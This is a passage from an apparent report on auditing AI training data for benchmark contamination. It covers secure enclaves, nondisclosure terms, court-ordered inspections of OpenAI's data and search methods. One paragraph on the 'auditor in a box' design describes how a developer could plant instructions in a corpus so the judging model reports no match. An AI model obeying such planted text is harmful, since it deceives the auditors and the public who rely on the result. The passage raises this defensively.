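5. The program runs and releases the agreed result. The enclave then shuts down and its memory is lost.

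In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain that this does not remove the need for trust. A cloud company and a chip maker could together defeat the protection. The program also has to be safe, because an enclave will run even code that copies the data to an outside server. Both sides therefore need to inspect the code, which is awkward when the code is itself secret. The paper's solution is to let a party black out the sensitive parts of its program, while software confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. Arbor's auditor could use this to hide its extra checks for reworded questions.

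The first practical test across two organisations took place in 2024, when OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for Anthropic's confidential models and the institute's confidential data. Each side worked from mock versions, approved and signed the code, then sent its files to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

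The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the evaluation and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the computation. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the steps together, but it used a public model and five rows of data, so it could not show whether either would trust an enclave with something valuable. The outside researcher could also see the model's full design, which a developer would not normally accept. The team warned that large clusters of enclaves might leak secrets through side channels, such as the timing of messages between chips.

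Two pilots using real confidential material followed in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. Until then, evaluators had usually relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) gives benchmark contamination as a main reason for the work.

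Even so, the evaluators had to trust Google in several places. AVERI could not inspect all of the model's code because Google had not rewritten all of it with open components, which was too much work for a pilot. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and a Google service signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy to confirm its hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues, who include staff of Google and AVERI, disclose these limits and plan to work on them.

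These pilots tested a model, so they can keep hidden questions from leaking during an evaluation but can't show whether the questions were already in the training data. A contamination audit would load the corpus instead of a model. If a token averages four bytes, Arbor's 15 trillion pretraining tokens come to about 60 terabytes, which an enclave could read in roughly 17 hours at one gigabyte per second. Searching text for copies doesn't require a large model, so in some ways the audit would be easier than the pilots.

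Extra computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Rajore and colleagues compared an enclave with a trusted third party's ordinary machine. Testing Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, took about 1% longer per item in the enclave. A much smaller model took about 18% longer, but only because each item took so little time to begin with. In both the 2024 and the 2026 pilots, the slow part was reviewing code and agreeing on terms. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, so Arbor should leave starting it to the auditor or a neutral party.

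The most serious weakness is that attestation verifies the code but not that the data is what Arbor used for training. If Arbor loaded a corpus with the benchmark questions removed, the enclave would search it correctly and sign a report that no questions matched. The auditor can reduce this risk by having the program hash every file and compare the hashes with a commitment that Arbor published before training. This would expose swapped files but not files that Arbor never declared.

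Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, would let Arbor and the auditor find the 20-grams their files share without showing each other the rest and without a special chip. It finds only exact matches, and cryptographic computing can require far more time and data transfer than ordinary computing. In the Llama 2 test, a related method took about 230 times as long as the ordinary machine and moved roughly 199,000 gigabytes of data instead of 26.

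### An auditor in a box

An ordinary search program can count shared 20-grams, but it can't judge whether a reworded passage is a copy of a test question. A person could, but would have to read Arbor's data. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted intermediary for problems that cryptography can't yet handle. A 2026 design called "auditor in a box" puts this into practice by running an open model inside an enclave.

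Arbor and the auditor would first negotiate a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the permitted output. The steps can include ordinary code and prompts for the model, and both sides sign the whole plan. They can test the prompts beforehand because anyone can download the model. For FieldTest, the plan might be to run a simple search for passages that resemble a question, then prompt the model to check whether each passage would reveal the answer.

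The plan also limits how much information can leave the box. One bit, a single yes or no, could report whether more than 10 questions had a match. Reporting the exact number of matched questions, from 0 to 1,000, takes about 10 bits, and reporting a yes or no for every question takes 1,000. Even if the model misbehaved, it could not get a document out through a one-bit answer. Because the limit applies to each run, Arbor would also want to cap the number of runs.

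The design includes appeals because the model will sometimes be wrong. If it mistakes a textbook sentence about food poisoning for a leaked question, Arbor could submit the rest of the page as evidence or propose a further question that would settle the matter. The model would judge the appeal inside the box, under prompts that both sides had signed. A public log records successful and failed appeals, so outsiders could see whether Arbor kept trying slightly different arguments until one worked.

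Appeals correct only false alarms. Arbor has every reason to challenge those, but nobody will appeal when the model misses a real leak. The designers suggest having the model flag more possible matches, since appeals make false alarms easy to fix. That helps with honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could plant text in the corpus that instructs the model to report no match, and could refine that text on its own copy of the model until it worked.

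The designers acknowledge this problem and several others. Enclave hardware can have security flaws. The model has to judge well and be open enough for both sides to examine, and it may lack information it needs. The box can also show that the agreed check ran on the files it received, but not that Arbor had no other files. To address this, they propose that an auditor with wide access to the company set up the check and return regularly to make sure it is still connected to the real systems.

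The designers have released a working prototype, but it is not ready for routine use. Tests of similar systems are still small. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also runs open models on private documents inside an enclave and uses a second model from a different company to supervise them. One of its test sets had 250 documents, whereas a first search of Arbor's 10 billion documents might produce many thousands of passages for the model to judge. For now, this approach would be most useful for sorting borderline matches in an audit where people also check a sample.

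### Security practice and the nondisclosure agreement

No single arrangement meets every need, so a sensible audit would combine several. Arbor's auditor could run the main search in an enclave, then visit the premises to read borderline passages and check the files against the training records. Both steps need ordinary security and a written agreement.

Hurel and colleagues list controls for each risk in their framework, most of them familiar from other kinds of computer security. Evaluators should pass a security assessment before they start, log in with hardware security keys and have access only to what the task requires. Their accounts should expire automatically when the work ends. The developer should log their sessions, and both sides should agree in advance how to report a breach. For access that might help someone copy a model, the framework also recommends reviewing the pattern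 of the evaluator's queries. In a contamination audit, those queries could reveal the hidden questions to the reviewer, so the reviewer should be someone outside Arbor.

The framework's contractual controls mainly prevent leaks and misuse. None of them guarantees that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome result. An agreement for a contamination audit needs at least six clauses:

- Permitted use: the auditor may use the data only to check the assertion, and may not train models on it or advise Arbor's rivals. The parties should also settle what the auditor does on finding something serious and unrelated, such as stolen records. Hurel and colleagues suggest non-compete terms to protect trade secrets, but a broad one could bar the auditor from auditing any other developer.
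- Adverse findings: the auditor may publish its conclusion by a fixed date, whatever the result, and may announce that Arbor ended the audit early. Otherwise Arbor could commission several audits and release only the best one. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI, which delayed the disclosure of who had funded FrontierMath, shows how much a confidentiality clause can hide.
- Developer review: Arbor gets a short period, perhaps ten working days, to mark trade secrets and personal data for redaction. It may not change the conclusion, the number of matches or the account of what the auditor could not see. An arbitrator whom both sides have chosen in advance settles disputes, and the published report shows where the redactions are.
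- Reports to regulators: the auditor may answer regulators' questions and report suspected offences without asking Arbor. US securities rules already forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. Contamination is seldom illegal in itself, but lying to investors about a model's scores could be.
- Retention: Hurel and colleagues include data destruction among their controls, but an auditor who destroys everything can't defend the report or let a second team check it. Auditors of US listed companies have to keep their records for seven years. Arbor's auditor could keep the search code, file hashes and counts, while an escrow agent holds the matched passages under seal. Arbor would probably still worry that a court could order the agent to hand them over.
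- Liability: the auditor pays for leaks that its own carelessness causes, up to an amount that it can insure, and has no such cap if it leaks data deliberately. Arbor gives up the right to sue over findings that the auditor reached in good faith. A research group with 20 staff could hardly afford to report a bad result without that protection.

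## What court-ordered inspections of training data have shown

Outside experts have already searched OpenAI's private training data under confidentiality rules. They worked for authors and news publishers suing the company for copyright infringement, so they looked for books and articles rather than test questions. They got access through discovery, the pretrial stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must let the other see relevant evidence. A judge can compel a side that refuses. These cases provide the best available record of how such a search works in practice, although most of the findings remain secret.

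### The authors' agreement

In September 2024, lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates, Paul Tremblay and other authors agreed with OpenAI on how their representatives could inspect its training data. *OpenAI Training Data to Be Inspected in Authors’ Copyright Cases* (Currier, 2024) quotes a Hollywood Reporter article that describes this as the first time OpenAI had opened the data for such a review.

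Under the terms Futurism reports, the inspectors would work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no connection to the internet or any shared network. They would have to show identification, sign a visitors' log and a nondisclosure agreement, and leave their electronics outside. They might be allowed to take notes but could not copy any data. A federal magistrate judge in California then adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

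After the authors' visit, the court ordered OpenAI to produce one complete dataset, called English Colang, in its original form, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a law firm's account. The court also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record, and told the two sides to file an updated security protocol under seal. So a court can make a developer hand over a whole dataset, but without the size, outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's training data the authors received.

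### The New York protocol

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. According to a later motion by these publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the Times asked in February 2024 for documents about the use of its articles in training and for a list of every item in the training data. In reply to one request, OpenAI offered an inspection of whatever pretraining data for ChatGPT's models it could find after a reasonable search. This was a much weaker promise than offering all the data, since the inspection would omit any dataset the search missed.

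At a hearing on 12 September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. It proposed a "sandbox", a single controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers could search the data themselves. The court questioned why that would be more efficient than having OpenAI run the search, but agreed to the plan.

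The rules are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2024), which both sides negotiated and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, approved on 4 October 2024:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Place and hours | A secure room at OpenAI's offices or another secure location it chose, from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days, with five days' notice |
| Equipment | A laptop connected to the computer holding the data but to no unauthorised machine, with search tools and a directory of the data |
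| Long searches | With notice, OpenAI had to make a reasonable effort to let automated searches run day and night |
| Extra software and files | The publishers had to supply them seven days ahead, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse them |
| Notes | Numbers of hits, file sizes, match scores and the names of files were allowed, but not copied training data or encrypted notes |
| Excerpts | The publishers could request limited printouts for court papers, and OpenAI had seven business days to supply them or object |
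| People | Each inspector signed a nondisclosure agreement and a daily log, and OpenAI learned their names five business days before their first visit |
| Monitoring | OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying |

Much of this would suit a contamination audit. An auditor mainly needs counts, and the rule on notes expressly allows them. The timetable for excerpts is also useful. If OpenAI objected to a printout, the two sides had three business days to discuss it, and the publishers could then go to the judge. In Arbor's agreement, the arbitrator would take the judge's place.

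The rule on software and files would cause trouble for an auditor looking for hidden test questions. The publishers risked little by giving OpenAI a file of articles they had already published, but an auditor who handed over hidden questions would give Arbor a week's warning of what to delete.

The protocol also has no procedure for proving that the data is complete. OpenAI could add data if it found more. The publishers could ask for missing data, but they had to rely on documents and witnesses to find out what was missing.

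Few people could see OpenAI's training data, which was labeled "attorneys' eyes only". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (March 2025) generally limits material with that label to outside lawyers, experts who sign an undertaking, court staff and up to five named in-house lawyers on each receiving side. Those in-house lawyers may not have a role in which they could use the material for competitive or editorial decisions.

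The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025) set a separate protocol for Microsoft, which the publishers are also suing. It covers only data used to post-train OpenAI's models, that is, to train them after pretraining. Microsoft said it had taken no part in the other stages, and the publishers reserved the right to dispute this. The other terms are almost the same, except that Microsoft didn't have to provide a directory of the data. The protocol is a useful precedent because it shows that a confidential inspection can include fine-tuning data.

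Source code has stricter rules, at least in the separate cases that authors brought in New York. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) keeps code on computers with no network connection. Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may see it, and they may not copy any of it into their notes. Training data falls under a separate protocol, which the two sides were still negotiating in March 2025. An auditor who wanted to check both Arbor's decontamination code and its data might therefore have to follow two sets of rules.

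### The search and the erased results

OpenAI gave the Times and the Daily News two virtual machines (simulated computers that run on someone else's hardware) for their searches. The newspapers' legal teams had spent more than 150 hours searching by 20 November 2024, according to techyes' *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). That is only about 18 working days for one person under the protocol's hours, although it doesn't include time when programs ran unattended.

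The publishers told the court that they had met nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They also complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and had shut down searches in progress.

On 14 November, the publishers lost their results on one of the two machines. They told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the programs and search results stored there. The techyes report describes the erasure as accidental.

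OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. According to OpenAI, no data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again.

OpenAI and the publishers agree that a change on OpenAI's side disrupted the publishers' files, but they disagree about who was to blame and how much it mattered. A search can be repeated if the underlying data hasn't changed, as OpenAI argues, but repeating it takes time, especially if the programs are gone too. Folder structure can also be important evidence, because a list of matching passages is much less useful if nobody can tell which dataset each one came from.

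Arbor's auditor could avoid most of this with little effort. The auditor should have its own storage on the machine, backed up every night, that Arbor's engineers can't change without written permission. Recording each day's counts in the notes would also help. Under the New York protocol, the publishers could take their notes away on a recordable device at the end of each day, so any counts in them would have survived. If the auditor had to start again, hashes of the files would show whether the second search covered the same data as the first.

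After the erasure, the publishers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. They then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI produced the results nine months after telling the court it could not conduct such searches. That would date the results to around June 2025. OpenAI therefore took over at least part of the searching that outsiders had begun.

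That may be a sensible compromise in a lawsuit, where the other side can question witnesses about the results. In a contamination audit, readers would again rely on the developer's search. The auditor could reduce that reliance by writing the search program, having Arbor include some documents known to contain test questions, and rerunning part of the search in person.

### The dispute over what OpenAI could search

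On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. They accuse the company of misleading them and the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and ChatGPT conversation logs.

The accusation concerns Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI project that included a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted text. The publishers say they first saw the name in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. They got a fuller explanation only after questioning Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf.

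After Monaco's first session of questioning, in January 2026, Judge Wang found that Monaco had been badly prepared and ordered three and a half more hours, according to a news report reposted by Currier. Wang put off a decision on sanctions until after the second session, which took place on 8 April.

The publishers say this second session showed that OpenAI already had tools for finding their articles in its training data when they sued. They also say OpenAI had "pruned" some of the resulting datasets, keeping the Times articles that a model was likely to reproduce and removing those below a threshold. The passages that would let outsiders check this are mostly blacked out, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) also notes that the public testimony is largely redacted. That article comes from the New York Times, a party to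 the case.

OpenAI responded to the news outlets' sanctions motion in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent. OpenAI also considers the disputed conduct routine in a hard-fought case and says the publishers have mischaracterised events, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

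Some of OpenAI's earlier arguments appear in the publishers' motion. In 2025, OpenAI told the publishers that the Giraffe tool they had identified did not work in a way that fitted their request. In 2026, its lawyer told the court that the Giraffe analysis was meant to answer a different question from the publishers', but admitted that the two questions were closely related.

These positions are closer than they sound, because a company can have a tool that finds certain articles in certain datasets and still be unable to search all its training data quickly for any text. If that was OpenAI's situation in 2024, its statement to the court may have been technically defensible but unhelpful. But the statement was seriously misleading if OpenAI had already run the searches the publishers wanted. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without the redacted testimony.

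OpenAI's list of the year's court filings includes no ruling on the sanctions motion, but the list is selective. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the main question in the case, whether training on the articles was fair use under copyright law, was still undecided at the start of November.

Whatever the court decides, Arbor's auditor should first ask for a written list of all Arbor's search tools and every search it has already run for benchmark material. The list should give each tool's match rule and the data it covers, and an engineer who worked on those searches should sign it. Developers that decontaminate their data must have some way of finding test questions in it, so a reply that the data can't be searched would be hard to accept.

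The case also shows that inspectors can have access to a file without knowing what it is. The publishers spent months trying to get a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations, while OpenAI resisted. In May 2026, OpenAI told them that the set had been on the training-data machine since April 2025. The publishers think that OpenAI either put it there unknowingly or concealed the fact. Either way, an auditor needs more than a directory with short descriptions. Somebody who knows the data has to explain what each file contains and how the company used it.

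A further dispute may arise over data that no longer exists. According to the publishers' motion, the authors planned a separate motion over OpenAI's alleged destruction of book-related data.

### From copyright to contamination

Similar lawsuits against other developers have also produced access disputes. The lawyers for Silverman, Coates and Tremblay brought a comparable case against Meta. According to OpenAI, Anthropic was willing to hand over five million user conversations in another lawsuit. Conversations show what a model wrote, but they can't replace a search of the training corpus.

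The same limit applies to one of the few numbers that the OpenAI litigation has made public. In an October 2026 brief, OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers dispute the sample, partly because OpenAI replaced some of the conversations they had selected. They say it replaced about 10% because of deletions and processing errors. Even a perfect sample would show only how often ChatGPT repeated articles to users.

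A contamination search should be easier than a copyright search in some ways. Rijo reports that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, whereas FieldTest has 1,000 short questions. The auditor could also build and test the whole search program before arriving, because the questions and the match rule are fixed in advance.

The audit is harder in another way. A publisher can make a strong case by finding many of its articles, even if the search misses many more. Arbor's assertion depends on a count, so a search good enough to prove copying may be much too weak for the audit. The publishers' motion doesn't describe the match rule they used on the training data, so the case offers little guidance on how thorough a search has to be.

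The millions of dollars that OpenAI spent are also not a reasonable estimate of what Arbor would spend on an audit. To support their request for sanctions, the publishers cite at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences, as well as many flights across the country. They want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the sandbox. Most of this expense comes from disputes over access between two sides that don't trust each other, and much of it concerns ChatGPT's conversations, not its training data. A developer that had agreed to an audit would have less reason to refuse software or argue over definitions, so the audit should cost far less.

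But the same conflict gave the publishers powers that an invited auditor lacks. The court ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence, produce records and send its witness back for more questions. Arbor's auditor could not compel any of this. If Arbor refused to explain a file, the auditor could only withdraw or report the refusal. The publishers' experience suggests that even a court's powers don't guarantee quick answers. Their complaints about training data go back to the first months of the case.

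The judge's power also mattered for redaction. When OpenAI first produced the 20 million conversations in December 2025, it had used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions, almost 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version about five weeks later. OpenAI had privacy reasons to be cautious, because these were real users' chats. Arbor would have similar reasons if its fine-tuning data included conversations, and an overcautious filter could easily black out the test questions the auditor was looking for. The auditor should run the search before anything is redacted, and redact only the report.

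The biggest difference is in what the public learns. The October brief exists in two versions, one redacted for the public and one under seal. Some material eventually becomes public. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, discuss newly unsealed evidence that could strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks. But material becomes public when it helps decide a legal dispute, and judges in copyright cases don't have to decide whether a benchmark score is sound. If one of the publishers' experts had found a folder of MMLU questions and answers, the confidentiality rules would have barred that expert from telling the people who rely on the score.

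## Searching the corpus and judging the matches

Arbor's auditor can't rely on a small random sample of documents, because contaminated ones are usually far too rare. Financial auditors seldom check every invoice, because they can learn a lot about how common errors are from such a sample. If 60 randomly chosen invoices are all correct, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the company's invoices are wrong, whether the company has ten thousand invoices or ten million.

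### Why a random sample isn't enough

Suppose that k of the N documents in a corpus contain a test question, and the auditor reads n documents chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one contaminated document is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−kn/N)

Arbor's pretraining corpus has 10 billion documents. If 1,000 of them are contaminated and the auditor reads a million chosen at random, kn/N is 0.1 and the chance of finding at least one contaminated document is about 9.5%.

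A clean sample sets an upper limit on contamination, but a very high one. When n random documents are all clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For a sample of a million, the limit is three in a million, or 30,000 documents in the whole corpus, which is enough for 30 documents on each of FieldTest's 1,000 questions.

Arbor asserts that at most 10 questions have matches in the corpus, so 11 documents that each match a different question would make the assertion false. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of those 11, the auditor would have to read about 2.4 billion documents, or 24% of the corpus. Sampling more heavily from exam-preparation sites and forums would improve the odds only if the matching documents came from those sources. Searching the whole corpus with software makes more sense.

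### Exact search across the whole corpus

A program that applies one fixed match rule can be simple. Arbor's rule uses 20-grams, and FieldTest has about 181,000 of them. The program keeps these in memory, reads through the corpus once and records every place where one appears.

An auditor who then wants to try another rule or follow up a suspicious phrase has to read the whole corpus again. An index avoids this. The classic design is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. The drawback is the index's size, which in one earlier system was about six times that of the text.

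Infini-gram mini, the search tool that Xu and colleagues built, uses a more compact index called an FM-index. The FM-index rearranges the text into a form that compresses well and keeps only every 32nd entry of the sorted list. The program has to work out the missing entries when it needs them, which slows down searches, but the index is 44% of the size of the text.

Xu and colleagues indexed about 46 terabytes of public text. This took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and they calculate that 75 such machines would have needed 19 hours. At the same rate, indexing Arbor's 60 terabytes would take one such machine about 66 days, and the index would fill about 26 terabytes. Counting the copies of a short phrase takes at most 0.4 seconds. For a phrase of 1,000 characters, it takes 8 seconds in one corpus and 25 in another. Exact search is no harder on private text, so a developer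 can't reasonably refuse an audit by saying its corpus is too big to search.

Contamination rates vary widely across corpora and benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, 32.6% of the sampled items from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, were dirty under the 80% rule, compared with 1.4% in the Pile, an older public dataset. None of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench were dirty in any of the corpora.

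Contamination rates can vary widely between crawls of the web, so an auditor who skips one crawl can miss most of a leak. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public website, lists results for several Common Crawl releases. In one release from spring 2025, 0.7% of the items from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, were dirty. The figure was 74.2% in the next release listed and 7.3% in the one after that. The rate for MGSM, a benchmark made from GSM8K problems, rose from 0.8% to 72.8% between the first two of these releases, so the crawler had probably picked up a copy of the test set.

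### Reworded and translated questions

Infini-gram mini counts a capital letter or an extra comma as a difference, so it will miss a copy with enough small edits. The tool in *SoftMatcha 2* can also find inexact matches, because it represents each word as a list of numbers that is similar for related words, such as "gold" and "silver". It builds up variants of the search phrase one word at a time and drops any that don't occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of possibilities manageable.

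On a public dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these tolerant searches finished within 0.3 seconds. The index took 54 hours to build and filled 21.6 terabytes, more than three times the size of the text. Infini-gram mini ran out of time on the same dataset. It took 22 hours on a fifth of the data, which is roughly the speed that Xu and colleagues report, so it probably ran out of time because it was using a single machine.

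Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 items from seven benchmarks, and the tolerant search added only 36, so light edits contributed little to the total. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real contamination. Eighteen of these had small changes in wording, and 11 had the same template with different numbers. For example, one test problem is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. A page in the corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. Arguably, a model that learns from this page has learned to solve such problems, as the benchmark intends.

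Embedding search can find a test question even when it has been reworded so thoroughly that it shares hardly any phrases with the original. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a whole passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor computes an embedding for every test question and every passage in the corpus, then examines the closest pairs.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried this on the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers had already decontaminated. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total, which took about two days on eight H100 AI chips. For each test item, they took 100 close passages from each of five datasets. An AI model judged whether each passage was a "semantic duplicate",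 meaning that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. A stronger model rechecked the passages that the first had flagged.

By this standard, the data contained duplicates of 76% of the Codeforces problems and of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The Codeforces figure was 78% in the first version of the paper, from February 2026.

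The definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the same algorithm solves two different problems. In another MBPP pair, the test item asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and the duplicate is such a function in a different programming language. Any large collection of code will include that formula. The Codeforces result is more worrying because those problems are much harder, and having already seen the key idea is a real advantage.

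Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because the first judge missed some real duplicates. On 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, it missed up to 30% of the duplicates in one category and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But each test item has 500 candidates, so if the two checks together wrongly accepted just 1% of them, a typical item would have about five false duplicates, and nearly every item would look contaminated. The MBPP result is probably safe, because about 40 of every 100 randomly sampled candidates were duplicates. Duplicates were much rarer for Codeforces, so that figure depends more on the judges' accuracy.

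The search also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, was in Olmo's reinforcement-learning data word for word. The Olmo team had reported scores on this benchmark and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the data is public.

At the speed Spiesberger and colleagues achieved, embedding Arbor's whole pretraining corpus would take about 89,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4% of what pretraining took. Arbor has the compute to do this, but a small research group does not. Eight chips could embed the whole fine-tuning corpus in under four hours if its 5 million examples average 1,000 tokens.

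Translation can remove all the shared wording. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four open models on English training questions, with and without Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions. All four scored higher on the English test when the translations were included. The largest gain was from 57.7% to 69.0%, and the smallest from 55.3% to 58.1%. Including the translations also increased the amount of training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

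An English n-gram search would find none of those Arabic copies. Arbor's auditor could translate FieldTest into the main languages of the corpus and search again, but two translators rarely choose the same words, so a multilingual embedding model would work better. This kind of leak may be uncommon, since only 1% to 2% of the duplicates in the Olmo data were in a different human language from the test item.

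### How the match rule changes the verdict

At most 1.8% of MBPP's problems were dirty in the corpora on Infini-gram mini's website, while Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of all of them in Olmo's data. The corpora differ, but most of the gap must come from the audits' different rules for what counts as a match.

Spiesberger and colleagues also reproduced filters that developers have described and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed:

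| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All of these and several others together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The developers' filters look for copied text, and most of the pairs share only a method, so these low figures don't show that the developers were careless. Anthropic's description of its filter is also open to interpretation, so the reproduction may differ from the filter Anthropic ran. Still, about 15% of the Codeforces pairs were nearly word-for-word restatements, and all the filters together removed fewer than 11%.

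Arbor's rule is easy to defeat, even by accident. A 200-token question has 181 20-grams, and changing one token in the middle destroys 20 of them. Five changes, spaced well apart, leave 81, which is less than half, so the copy no longer counts as a match. A vendor could do this by replacing five names in a word problem. If someone changed every 20th token, no 20-gram would survive, but 70 of the question's 188 13-grams would. A rule that required only one shared 13-gram would therefore flag the copy.

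The looser rule can flag pages that contain no test questions. If every FieldTest question began with the same line of instructions, a single 13-gram from that line could match any page that contained the line. The auditor should remove such standard wording before searching.

A two-stage rule can also reduce false alarms. *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) describes one for a small model trained on a single chip. A document that shares a 13-gram with a benchmark item becomes a candidate, and the filter removes it only if enough tokens appear in the same order in both texts to reach an overlap ratio of 0.60. The filter removed 23 examples from a dataset that ended up with almost 3 million records. A reworded copy without a shared 13-gram never reaches the second stage, so Li is right to call the result "not a proof of zero contamination".

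Rules also differ on whether a match must include the answer. In DCLM-baseline, 83% of the dirty items appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, and 11% appeared without any answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30%. An auditor who ignored questions without answers would report about 30% fewer dirty items for that crawl.

Arbor's auditor has to apply the rule in the assertion, but would be wise to choose at least one looser rule before the search starts and count the matches under it too. If 8 questions match under the strict rule and 300 under the looser one, the assertion may be true but is not very reassuring.

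### Testing the search and settling doubtful matches

The auditor also needs to measure the search's recall. Nobody knows how many copies the real corpus contains, so the auditor has to plant some in a test copy:

1. Copy a few million documents from the corpus into a separate test set.
2. Hide altered FieldTest questions in some of them, for example 100 verbatim copies, 100 reworded ones and 100 translations.
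3. Add 100 decoys, which are new questions on the same topics that aren't copies of anything in FieldTest.
4. Run everything through Arbor's own text processing, which may change symbols or line breaks.
5. Have someone who doesn't know where the planted questions are carry out the search.
6. Count how many copies of each kind the search found and how many decoys it flagged, then delete the test set so that it never ends up in training data.

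Shihab and colleagues used a similar design to test detectors that work from a model's behaviour. They added 200 SQuAD items to the training text and kept 200 others out for comparison.

Recall is a rate, so a small sample is enough to estimate it. If the search finds all 100 verbatim copies, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds more than 97% of such copies. If it finds 60 of the 100 reworded copies, its recall for them is about 60%, give or take 10 points. The auditor can then adjust the count from the real corpus for the copies the search probably missed.

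These estimates apply only to copies that resemble the planted ones. If the auditor rewords questions by swapping in synonyms, the test gives little evidence of whether the search would find questions that a vendor rewrote from scratch. Different people should therefore write the reworded versions, and some should try to write versions the search will miss. For example, *SoftMatcha 2* reports that its tool can't match "U.S." with "United States".

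Exact matches seldom need much judgement. Xu and colleagues had an AI model sort theirs, and only 1% to 3% were false alarms, mostly very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", that also appeared in unrelated dialogue. Looser searches produce many more borderline cases. If an AI model sorts these first, the sample that people check should include passages it rejected, because the AI judge in the Olmo study mostly erred by rejecting real duplicates.

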